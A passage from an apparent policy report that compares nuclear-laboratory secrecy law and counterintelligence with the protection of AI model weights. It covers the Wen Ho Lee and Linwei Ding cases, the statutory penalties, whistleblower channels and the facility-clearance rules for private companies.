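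Investigators searched Lee's office computer thoroughly only after Los Alamos dismissed Lee in March 1999. They found that Lee had moved about 800 megabytes of simulation codes and weapons data from the classified network to an open one, and had copied much of it onto portable tapes. They never found seven of the tapes, which Lee said had gone into the laboratory's trash.

Prosecutors brought 59 charges, none of which accused Lee of giving anything to China. Lee spent 278 days in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty in September 2000 to one count of unlawfully keeping defense information. An FBI agent had by then admitted giving inaccurate testimony against Lee at a bail hearing. The judge sentenced Lee to time served and apologized for how the government had held him. In 2006 the government and five news organizations paid Lee more than $1.6 million to settle a lawsuit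 over leaks of personal information.

The case therefore proved that Lee had copied the files, but not why. Nobody proved that Lee had leaked information about the W88 warhead, or that the leak had come from Los Alamos, since hundreds of offices and companies had received documents about it. Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said investigators had singled Lee out for being ethnically Chinese, which the government denied.

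A U.S. Senate report on the investigation criticized the FBI for giving the case too few resources, and both agencies for repeatedly failing to share information or follow up on it. In the most striking failure, the FBI believed it needed a court order to search the computers Lee used, because it did not find out that Lee had signed a form in 1995 accepting that the laboratory could monitor and audit them. For almost three years nobody looked at the files that would have revealed the copying, even though the law allowed it.

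Any AI company can have its staff sign a form like that. The company would also have a better chance of noticing a theft of its model weights, because a large model's weights are thousands of times as large as the files Lee copied.

### How well the system has worked since

In June 1999 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, called the Energy Department "incapable of reforming itself". Congress responded that year by creating the NNSA and, to fix poor coordination, giving it its own counterintelligence office alongside the one the president had just set up. The Senate's intelligence committee complained in 2002 that the two offices shared headquarters staff and that the division was harming the management of investigations. The department repeatedly asked for a merger, and Congress agreed to one in 2006, as the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence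 Reform at the Department of Energy* recounts.

The insider-threat program had a similar problem. In May 2023 the Government Accountability Office reported that the department had still not put seven required measures in place more than eight years after starting the program. One reason was that the security office was responsible for the program overall while the counterintelligence office analyzed the incidents. The 2026 order puts the counterintelligence office's director in charge of the whole program, which at least ends that division of responsibility.

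Counterintelligence officers have had some success. In 2017 one of them asked Turab Lookman, a Los Alamos scientist, about the Thousand Talents Program, through which China recruits researchers working abroad. Lookman falsely denied having applied, and in 2020 he pleaded guilty to making a false statement. The court sentenced him to five years of probation and a $75,000 fine. If he had lied to a private employer, the employer could usually have done no more than dismiss him.

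The system as a whole is hard to judge from cases like these, because failures lead to public reports, while an officer who quietly persuades a scientist to break off a suspicious friendship leaves no public record. The known failures, though, mostly come from agencies not using powers they had or not telling each other what they knew, and a company with the same powers could fail in the same ways.

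Some members of Congress want to rely less on the officers' judgment. In 2026 the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would stop national intelligence funding for the national laboratories unless they refuse entry to anyone from a country of concern, such as China, Russia or Iran. A defense law passed in 2024 already keeps most citizens of these countries out of the nonpublic parts of the weapons laboratories unless the department grants a waiver, so the bill would matter most at the other laboratories, which do largely unclassified science. Senators wrote in 2024 that about 40,000 foreign citizens, more than 8,000 of them from China and Russia, had gained access to the national laboratories' sites, information or technology in one year.

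A ban is simpler than reviewing thousands of visitors, and no host can argue for an exception. But it would also exclude researchers whom the officers consider harmless, and it would not cover citizens such as Lee. Unless Congress makes an exception, the penalty for breaking the ban might also cut funding for the laboratory's counterintelligence office, which gets its money from the same intelligence program.

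### What AI companies have built

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a November 2026 Financial Times report on the companies' defenses, which cited people familiar with their plans. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. It has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices and separated visitors' meeting rooms from private ones. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

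Before it listed its shares in November, Anthropic said in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states or competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. The statement about fake applicants is stronger evidence than an anonymous quotation because a company has a legal duty not to mislead investors in such a filing. But companies also list risks to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic did not say how many fake applicants there had been or who had sent them.

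The best-documented incident happened at OpenAI. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco on September 30. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research and dealings with the government.

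The room had no camera, but nearby cameras had recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer from Saudi Arabia who was not authorized to use it, close to it almost a dozen times. According to the FBI, OpenAI added a camera, which filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) also reports that staff opened a bag Alfozan had left unattended and found a second recorder beside Alfozan's identification. According to the complaint, Alfozan had also used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms and their calendars. OpenAI used its own AI models to help trace the device, dismissed Alfozan, and said it had no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

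The FBI arrested Alfozan on October 9, nine days after the discovery, and prosecutors brought a charge of intercepting conversations, a crime that does not require proof of a link to a foreign state. They raised such a link when arguing against bail, citing Alfozan's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). A judge first kept Alfozan in jail, but the court later allowed release on a $1 million bond. In late November prosecutors asked the court to reverse that decision, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). No court has yet decided whether Alfozan is guilty or was working for anyone else.

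If the allegations are true, OpenAI's team handled the early investigation well, using cameras, logs and a search on its own premises, but the most sensitive conversations had taken place in a room where an engineer could leave a recorder unseen. Nobody may bring a personal recording device into a secure room built to the intelligence agencies' standard. A hidden microphone can pick up training methods and business plans, though it can't copy a model's weights.

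A company can do much less once the spying moves off its premises. In November 2026 prosecutors charged a Russian, Igor D'iu, with acting as an agent of Moscow in a campaign against employees of a defense technology company. The indictment does not name the company, but *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin 2026) identifies it as Palantir. Those involved allegedly compiled files on employees and their families, photographed laptop screens in cafés near the company's Palo Alto offices, and once followed a woman by car for nearly 30 miles, until she found a police patrol car. A company can give staff privacy screens and tell them whom to call, but only the government could connect the café photography to Russian intelligence.

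The chipmaker Nvidia had to rely on the government to warn it privately about particular people or threats. In December members of Congress questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about a woman he had dated, and some accused him of "willful blindness" to the security risks, according to Scripps News' *Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security risks* (2026). Xinhua's *Nvidia's Huang rejects spy allegations in U.S. congressional hearing* (2026) reports that Huang said he did not believe she was a Chinese spy and that the government had never given him such a warning, known as a defensive briefing. It also reports that the FBI has found no intelligence showing that she works for China's spy services, but Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency and has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

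Nvidia's board had already reinstated Huang, who had stepped down on November 12. Its own investigation was unfinished, but the board said senior officials had assured it that his return posed no security risk, according to CNA's *Nvidia's Huang faces US Congress grilling over spy scandal* (2026). The directors had little choice but to trust the officials because they could not read the intelligence themselves.

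### How far a company may watch its own staff

An American employer has wide freedom to monitor and control its own systems. It can read messages on work accounts, record which files an engineer opens, and block unapproved USB drives. Federal wiretap law generally forbids intercepting other people's communications, but makes exceptions for consent and for some ordinary business uses. Companies therefore usually tell new employees in writing that they monitor work systems, much as Los Alamos told Lee.

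Companies have less freedom to listen to conversations. In California, everyone in a confidential conversation must agree before anyone records it. If OpenAI had secretly recorded sound in its conference room to catch the person who planted the device, it could have broken the law itself. Cameras that don't record sound are generally legal, except in restrooms and changing rooms.

A company has little power to investigate an employee's private life. A California employer can't demand the password to a personal social media account or secretly put a tracking device on an employee's car. Breaking into an employee's private email account is a federal crime, even if the company has good reason to suspect the employee. The FBI could ask a judge for access to it.

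Company monitoring that flags employees who download unusual files or talk to outsiders will flag whistleblowers as well as spies. California law forbids retaliation against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking, and federal labor law limits spying on staff who organize over pay or conditions. A company can reduce the risk of abuse by requiring someone outside the insider-risk team to approve each investigation. The director of the Energy Department's counterintelligence office must report possibly unlawful intelligence activities to an oversight board that advises the president, a check that company teams don't have.

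The table compares who can do what about a suspected spy.

| Measure | Counterintelligence office at a weapons laboratory | FBI | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the suspect's work computer | Yes | With the employer's consent or a court order | Yes |
| Read intelligence reports about the suspect's foreign contacts | Yes | Yes | Only through cleared staff, and only if an agency shares them |
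| Tap the suspect's private telephone | No | With a court order | No |
| Report a suspected leak to the FBI | Compulsory for classified information | Receives the report | Voluntary |

A company also cannot investigate a foreign intelligence service the way the CIA or the NSA can. It can buy research based on public records from firms such as Strider. Constantin reports that Strider's chief executive thinks states now target big technology companies the way they target other countries. Public-records research might show that a supplier belongs to a foreign military university, but it will not reveal what officers at that university's intelligence service say to each other. A company that hacked their computers to find out would be committing a crime.

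### Getting the government's help

Former intelligence officers bring companies useful knowledge of how foreign services approach targets and whom to call at the FBI. However, they no longer see new intelligence and are not allowed to share the secrets they remember.

The government has begun to offer some of what is missing. On December 8, 2026, the NSA said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies' "models, research, and people", and that it was working with the companies on a common defense. The statement also denied reports that the agency was slowing down the technology (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The NSA intercepts foreign communications, so it may well know which company or employee a foreign service is targeting. It did not say which companies it was helping, or whether it would warn them about individuals.

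*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends designating advanced AI companies as critical infrastructure so that they receive more federal threat intelligence. That would probably help most against hackers, because agencies can share the technical traces of an attack without naming anyone. A warning that a particular engineer has met a foreign officer is harder to share, because it could expose the source and, if wrong, could ruin an innocent person's career, as the Lee case showed.

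Most insider-risk work is at step one of the five-step scale, because a company can monitor its own systems and hire former officers without anyone's permission. Reading classified reports takes at least step two, because the reader needs a clearance and a sponsor, and an agency still has to decide to share the reports. At step three, agencies can use their existing authority to give unclassified warnings or assign an agent to work with a company. The partnership program under NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum, is also at step three. At step four, Congress would have to pass a law to require every developer to report suspected theft of its weights and the FBI to share what it knows in return.

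A company cannot obtain the power to tap a suspect's telephone, which belongs to the FBI and the courts. Triad, the contractor that runs Los Alamos, doesn't have it either, even though the government owns the site. An AI developer can already ask the FBI to use this power, but it must first notice something worth reporting.

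## Criminal and civil penalties for disclosure

The penalty for passing secrets abroad depends on the kind of secret. Anyone who gives nuclear weapons data to a foreign state can go to prison for life. The maximum sentence for passing on an AI company's trade secrets is 15 years. An engineer who stole Google's trade secrets was sentenced to just under one year.

### Offenses under the Atomic Energy Act

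The Atomic Energy Act sets the penalty for disclosing Restricted Data according to the offender's state of mind. 42 U.S.C. § 2274 allows a sentence of up to life in prison for anyone who discloses the data intending to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. If prosecutors can prove only that the person had reason to believe the disclosure would do either, the maximum is ten years.

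Attempts and conspiracies carry the same penalties as completed disclosures, so the FBI can use undercover agents to catch people before a foreign state receives anything. Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy nuclear engineer, offered submarine reactor designs to another country and delivered some of them to FBI agents posing as its representatives. He and his wife, Diana, admitted conspiring to communicate Restricted Data, and in 2022 a judge sentenced him to about 19 years and her to about 22. Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a former Los Alamos physicist, gave Restricted Data to an agent posing as a Venezuelan official. He admitted having reason to believe that it would help Venezuela, and was sentenced to five years in 2015.

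Section 2274 applies to anyone who has the data, "lawfully or unlawfully", so it covers the physicist who made a drawing, a burglar who stole it, and a journalist who received a leaked copy.

Two more sections can apply before anyone discloses information. Section 2275 covers acquiring Restricted Data, and section 2276 covers removing, hiding, altering or destroying certain records that contain it. Both allow a life sentence, but only if the person intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee under both sections but dropped those charges as part of the plea deal. Under the U.S. Code, prosecutors have ten years to bring a case under any of these three sections, compared with the usual five for federal crimes.

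Section 2277 is much milder. It covers current and former officials, contractors and their employees who knowingly give Restricted Data to someone not authorized to receive it. The maximum penalty is a $12,500 fine, with no prison term. By contrast, photographing a protected nuclear installation without permission can bring a year in prison under section 2278b.

### How the Espionage Act fills the gap

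An insider who leaks a bomb design without meaning to help a foreign state could still go to prison, because the Atomic Energy Act leaves prosecutors free to use other laws (section 2279 in the U.S. Code). The main one is the Espionage Act of 1917, which protects information relating to the national defense.

Under section 793 of title 18, a person who willfully gives a defense document to someone not entitled to it faces up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the leaker wanted to harm the country, but if the leaker passed on the information orally, they must show that the leaker had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The section also applies to people who keep defense documents without authorization or lose them through gross negligence.

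Section 794 covers giving defense information to a foreign government with intent or reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help that government. The maximum sentence is life in prison, or death in some cases, including those that directly concern nuclear weapons. Congress removed the death penalty from the Atomic Energy Act's disclosure offenses in 1969, so a nuclear spy can face a harsher sentence under Section 794.

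The Espionage Act would probably not protect a commercial model. Courts have generally limited it to information that the government itself keeps secret, so a company's decision to keep its weights secret does not turn them into defense information. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), an appeals court overturned an espionage conviction for sending Germany reports on American aircraft makers, because the information came from lawful sources and the armed forces had not tried to keep it secret. A prosecutor could argue that a model the military uses is different, especially if the government has restricted access to it.

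### Who can prosecute, and what contractors pay

Under the U.S. Code, the FBI investigates violations of the Atomic Energy Act and only the Attorney General can start a case, so a laboratory that wants a leaker punished can only refer the case. Until 1990, the Attorney General had to expressly direct the most serious prosecutions. An archived page of the Justice Department's manual, *Atomic Energy Act*, assigns every case under sections 2274 to 2278 to the department's internal security prosecutors in Washington, whose work has since moved to the National Security Division.

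The Department of Energy can fine contractors without involving prosecutors. Under section 2282b of title 42 and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedural Rules for the Assessment of Civil Penalties* (2005), a company can be fined up to $187,668 for each violation if it or an employee breaks the rules on classified information. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The department needs to prove its case only by a preponderance of the evidence. It cannot fine individual employees, and its total fines in a year against certain contractors named in the Atomic Energy Act cannot exceed the fees they earned that year.

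The Energy Secretary can order a contractor to correct a problem that puts secrets at risk, even if the contractor has broken no rule, and can fine the contractor for disobeying. The Department of Energy included its regulations on these penalties in its 2026 plan to give regulations expiry dates. If the regulations lapsed, the statute would still authorize fines, but the department would lose its detailed procedure for imposing them.

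An AI developer whose model weights are stolen or leaked usually owes the government nothing. The closest equivalent to a laboratory contractor's civil penalty is in California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. If a developer doesn't follow its published plan, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is more than a laboratory contractor can owe per violation, but the developer writes its own plan, while a contractor such as Triad must follow rules written by the Department of Energy.

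### Crimes and lawsuits that protect model weights

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two federal crimes of stealing trade secrets. Section 1831 applies if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, an organization it controls or one of its agents. Section 1832 covers commercial theft. Prosecutors must prove that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically and intended or knew that the theft would injure the owner.

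Prosecutors must also prove that the stolen material was legally a trade secret. Model weights on a restricted server should easily qualify, but a training method that much of the industry has worked out might not. In a Restricted Data case, by contrast, prosecutors don't have to show that the data had commercial value or that its owner guarded it carefully.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act adds penalties for breaking into computers. This table compares the main criminal laws and their fines for individuals.

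| Section | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, 2274(a) | Disclosing Restricted Data, intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life | $100,000 |
| Atomic Energy Act, 2274(b) | Disclosing it with reason to believe that this would result | 10 years | $50,000 |
| Atomic Energy Act, 2275 | Acquiring it with the intent in 2274(a) | Life | $100,000 |
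| Atomic Energy Act, 2276 | Removing, altering or destroying certain records of it with the same intent | Life | $20,000 |
| Atomic Energy Act, 2277 | Knowing disclosure by an insider to an unauthorized person | None | $12,500 |
| Espionage Act, 793 | Willfully giving a defense document to someone not entitled to it, or keeping one without authorization | 10 years | $250,000 |
| Espionage Act, 794 | Giving defense information to a foreign government, with intent or reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help that government | Life, or death in some cases | $250,000 |
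| Economic Espionage Act, 1831 | Stealing a trade secret, intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, an organization it controls or its agent | 15 years | $5 million |
| Economic Espionage Act, 1832 | Stealing a trade secret for someone else's economic benefit, intending or knowing that this will injure the owner | 10 years | $250,000 |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 1030(a)(2) | Intentionally getting information from a computer without authorization | 5 years for a first offense, if done for profit or if the information is worth over $5,000 | $250,000 |

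A general federal law lets courts impose fines of up to $250,000 for a felony, even where the Atomic Energy Act sets a lower fine. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, stealing Restricted Data or classified information from a computer and passing it on carries up to ten years in prison for a first offense.

A company can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 without involving a prosecutor. It can recover its losses and the thief's gains, and a court can add up to twice that sum if the theft was willful and malicious. The court can also order the thief to stop using the secret and, in extraordinary cases, have officers seize the copied files before the thief knows about the lawsuit. The company can dismiss an employee without waiting for a verdict.

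### United States v. Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 to April 2023 he took more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. The pages described Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The charges did not concern model weights.

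Ding copied text from internal documents into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. He then founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told potential investors he could copy and modify Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

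Prosecutors indicted Ding in March 2024 and eventually charged him with 14 counts, one under section 1831 and one under section 1832 for each of seven categories of secrets. To show a link to the Chinese state, they cited his application to a government talent program in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China match international levels of computing power. They also presented evidence that he planned to work with two organizations controlled by the Chinese government. Ding's lawyers replied that the documents were not trade secrets and that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. In January 2026 the jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

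Judge Vince Chhabria had already ruled that section 1831 does not require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft, as Courthouse News reported. But he doubted that prosecutors had proved the necessary intent. They had told the jury that Ding committed the thefts by April 2023, but their evidence of his plans to work with state organizations dated from September onward. They might have argued that he stole the secrets again when he downloaded them in December, but they had not made that argument to the jury.

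In August, Judge Chhabria upheld Ding's theft convictions but acquitted him of economic espionage. Chhabria wrote that no evidence at trial suggested Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in the Chinese government, and that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

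Ding faced up to ten years on each remaining count. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced him to a year minus one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. By October Ding was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

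Sentences for stealing technology vary widely, so one lenient sentence does not set a standard for AI theft. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took files on missile-detection technology, received 46 months for a single count of trade-secret theft, according to the Justice Department. Another engineer, Walter Liew, received 15 years in 2014 after selling DuPont's process for making white pigment to Chinese state-owned companies. The ruling on intent matters more for AI developers, because many thieves will take files first and look for a buyer later.

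On October 19 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities of MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor, without having to prove Ding's intent to a jury. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, signed in January 2023, which covers foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. Americans may no longer invest in these entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

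### Why contracts and damages are not enough

Only a legislature can create a crime. At the start of the trial, Ding's lawyer accused Google and the prosecutors of turning the company's employee rules into criminal law. "You can be a bad employee," she told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). "That is not a crime." The jury still convicted Ding, because Congress had made the theft of trade secrets a crime.

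The Supreme Court applied a similar principle to computer crime in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to search a license-plate database, against department rules. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was allowed to use the database. Similarly, an engineer who is allowed to open a weights file does not exceed authorized access by copying it for a forbidden purpose. The engineer might do so by getting around a technical block on the file, so technical limits on access give a company more legal protection than a written policy does.

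A signed confidentiality agreement can still help prosecutors prove a crime that already exists in law. It is evidence that the company took reasonable care to protect its secrets and that the employee knew about the restrictions.

Lawsuits have little effect on a foreign state. Foreign governments are immune from most American lawsuits, and a Chinese court is unlikely to enforce an American judgment against a state laboratory. A state that wants a model for its military may also be willing to pay any damages. The engineer who copied the weights will rarely be able to pay for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* describes lawsuits and prosecutions as often falling short when the thieves or beneficiaries are overseas.

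Criminal charges have the same difficulty. Liew's customers belonged to the Pangang Group, the first Chinese state-owned enterprise that American prosecutors charged under the Economic Espionage Act. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* recounts that the companies spent years contesting whether the government had properly served them with a summons. They twice claimed immunity as state bodies and lost. The trial began on July 7, 2026, and six days later the government permanently dropped the case without explanation.

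Prison sentences can still deter the people a foreign intelligence service needs to recruit, because the service can pay a recruit's fine but cannot serve the sentence for them. But even a life sentence deters only people who expect to be caught, and the service can help a recruit leave the country before an arrest.

### Keeping a secret during the trial

Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980 because defendants charged with leaking classified information could threaten to reveal more of it in court unless the government dropped the case. Under the act, defendants must tell the court in advance which classified information they want to use, and the judge decides in a closed hearing whether it is relevant. The government can offer a summary or admit a fact instead. If the judge finds the substitute unfair and the Attorney General still refuses to release the information,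 the judge can dismiss the charges.

Defense lawyers normally need clearances to read classified evidence, but jurors do not. The government therefore sometimes has to choose between convicting a spy and protecting what the spy stole, and it may accept a more lenient plea deal to avoid a trial.

In a trade-secret prosecution, the judge must take steps to keep the secret confidential and must let its owner object under seal before ordering disclosure. But prosecutors control the case and decide which documents to use, and the defense can have experts examine them under a protective order. If the owner sues instead, it can drop the case when the risk of disclosure becomes too great.

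Model weights are easier to protect in court than training methods. An expert can show that two files are identical by comparing their digital fingerprints, without revealing the weights. To prove that someone stole a training method, a developer may have to explain how the method works and why competitors didn't already know it.

### Whom an employee may tell

Under section 1833(b) of federal trade-secret law, employees are immune from federal and state trade-secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include the secret in a court complaint filed under seal. A company that doesn't mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreements can't recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee who was never told about it.

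The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, and it doesn't allow an employee to break into files. It also requires a suspected violation of law, so an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous but legal may have no protection.

California's SB 53 goes further for some staff. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing or silencing employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The danger need not involve lawbreaking, and employees can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports. The protection does not extend to researchers without those safety responsibilities or cover sending evidence to a newspaper.

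Workers whose evidence of wrongdoing is classified can disclose it to fewer people. A 1999 law, 42 U.S.C. 7239, protects the Energy Department's defense staff, including contractors' employees, if they disclose classified evidence of lawbreaking or gross mismanagement to a short list of recipients. The list includes the department's inspector general, the FBI, and members and cleared staff of the congressional committees that oversee the department, but not local prosecutors or ordinary private lawyers.

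Courts have not accepted the public interest as a defense to Espionage Act charges. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, mailed a news site one classified report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems, and in 2018 she was sentenced to more than five years in prison. Stricter secrecy for AI companies could make it harder for the public to learn about dangerous models, unless Congress also widened the lawful channels for disclosure.

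### One engineer, two files

Suppose two engineers each copy a file they are allowed to use at work onto a portable drive, send it to a foreign intelligence officer, and a month later send it to a journalist. One engineer works at Los Alamos, and the file is a weapons simulation code. The other works for an AI developer in San Francisco, and the file contains the weights of an unreleased model.

An engineer who takes a copy of a classified file home from Los Alamos could face ten years in prison under the Espionage Act, whatever they planned to do with it. The maximum is life if prosecutors prove that the engineer meant to help a foreign state when taking it. An engineer who copies model weights at an AI company in San Francisco commits federal trade secret theft only if they intend someone other than the company to profit and know that the company will be harmed. Copying the weights is probably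 not hacking under *Van Buren*.

Sending the file to the foreign officer is the easiest step to prosecute. The Los Alamos engineer faces up to life in prison under the Atomic Energy Act, and possibly death under the Espionage Act, while the AI engineer faces up to 15 years for economic espionage. The gap in the Ding case would not help the AI engineer, because section 1831 also covers transmitting a secret, and the engineer knew who was receiving it. Prosecutors might add export-control charges, or a charge of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, which carries up to ten years. They used the foreign-agent charge against Ahmad Abouammo, a Twitter employee who gave information about Saudi dissidents to an associate of the Saudi crown prince for a watch and hundreds of thousands of dollars. A jury convicted Abouammo, according to the appeals court opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Abouammo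 Appendix*.

The laws protecting nuclear weapons secrets and those protecting a private AI developer's secrets differ most in how they treat a journalist who receives a leak. An engineer who gives weapons code to someone not authorized to receive it faces up to ten years in prison under the Espionage Act, even if the engineer wanted only to expose a safety problem. The wording of the Espionage Act and the Atomic Energy Act could cover the journalist too, although a prosecution would raise serious First Amendment objections. The government could also ask a court to stop publication.

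The AI engineer may have committed no federal crime by sending the weights to the journalist. Section 1832 requires intent to benefit someone economically, which an engineer who wants to warn the public may lack. California law could still apply, since copying computer data without permission can bring up to three years in prison. The company can dismiss and sue the engineer, but it would have more trouble suing a journalist who had no part in the theft and published something of public concern. A court might treat publishing the full weights, which would destroy the secret, differently from publishing an article about the model.

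The employers would face different consequences too. The government could fine Triad, cut its fee and eventually replace it. The AI developer would lose its secret and perhaps some customers, but it would owe California a penalty only if it had broken its own published plan or another duty under SB 53.

### Which penalties a company could obtain

Dismissal, damages and criminal trade-secret penalties are all at step one of the five-step scale. Criminal trade-secret law already protects any company that takes reasonable care of its secrets. A company with a government sponsor reaches step two, where the Espionage Act can cover its classified work for the government, and the Energy Department can fine it if the work is for that department. These step-two penalties do not protect the company's commercial weights.

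At step three, the Justice Department can prioritize cases involving the theft of AI secrets, and the State Department can sanction companies that benefit from the thefts. Neither department can lengthen a maximum sentence or make an unpaid leak to a journalist a federal crime. Those changes come at step four, along with federal fines for developers that protect their model weights poorly.

Congress could not copy the Atomic Energy Act's wording unchanged for such a law. Some developers publish their weights deliberately, and the law would have to distinguish these releases from theft. If disclosure were a crime only without the owner's consent, the law would still not stop a company from giving away a dangerous model.

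## Private companies that already work under nuclear secrecy rules

Federal secrecy rules already apply inside some privately owned buildings. Defense contractors keep classified files in their own offices, and a foreign-owned company in New Mexico enriches uranium with machines whose design is secret under the Atomic Energy Act. An AI developer can work under the same rules as the defense contractors if an agency wants its help with classified work. The uranium company's arrangement isn't available to it because no statute makes AI secrets classified.

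### Why a company needs a sponsor

The National Industrial Security Program governs companies that handle classified information. President George H. W. Bush created it by executive order in January 1993, and its rules are now in Part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which also investigates people for clearances, supervises most of these companies. The Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supervise nuclear work.

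Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor a company for a facility clearance; the company can't apply itself. The company must also need classified information to meet a legitimate government requirement, so a developer that only wants better protection for its own model weights doesn't qualify. The sponsor can act before a contract is awarded, for example if bidders have to read classified specifications.

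The company must also exist under US law, operate in the United States and have a record of honest dealing. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official who runs its insider-threat program all need clearances. At an AI developer the senior manager would probably be the chief executive, so the application would fail if the chief executive couldn't get a clearance. A cleared company still needs separate approval to store classified documents on its premises.

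A company also can't get staff cleared before it has classified work for them. The Code of Federal Regulations requires companies to request as few clearances as they can and forbids them to build up "a cache of cleared employees". A developer preparing for a quick switch to Security Level 5 therefore couldn't have a few hundred engineers cleared just in case.

DCSA reviews each company's security and rates it on a five-grade scale from superior to unsatisfactory. Companies must inspect themselves every year. If a company can't or won't protect classified information, the agency can revoke its clearance, and the company must return or dispose of the classified material it holds. The agency can instead take the milder step of invalidating the clearance, which bars the company from winning new classified contracts but lets it continue existing ones if the government customer agrees.

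Losing its clearance could put a company that depends on classified contracts out of business. A developer that earns most of its money from the public would lose only a small part of its business, so the threat gives the government less power over it. The agency can also end a clearance because the company no longer needs access, so the protection lasts only as long as the government work does.

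### Foreign owners and how companies limit their influence

A company fails the test of foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it has ever used it, to direct the company's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. The company fills in a form about its foreign shareholders, lenders, income and directors. Officials then weigh the answers and other factors, such as whether a foreign government is behind the investment and whether the investor's home country has a record of spying on the United States.

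Failing the test doesn't end the application. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* describes four main remedies for foreign ownership, with examples for the two mildest.

| Foreign investor's position | Remedy | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to appoint a director, such as a British citizen with 10 percent | Board resolution | The board names the investor and certifies every year that it has no access to classified information |
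| Entitled to a director but not in control, such as a Danish company with 25 percent | Security control agreement | The investor keeps its seat, and at least one cleared American joins the board as an outside director |
| In control | Special security agreement | The investor keeps a minority of seats, and the company may need a special finding before it can see the most sensitive secrets |
| In control | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Three cleared Americans with no previous ties to the company or investor vote the investor's shares |

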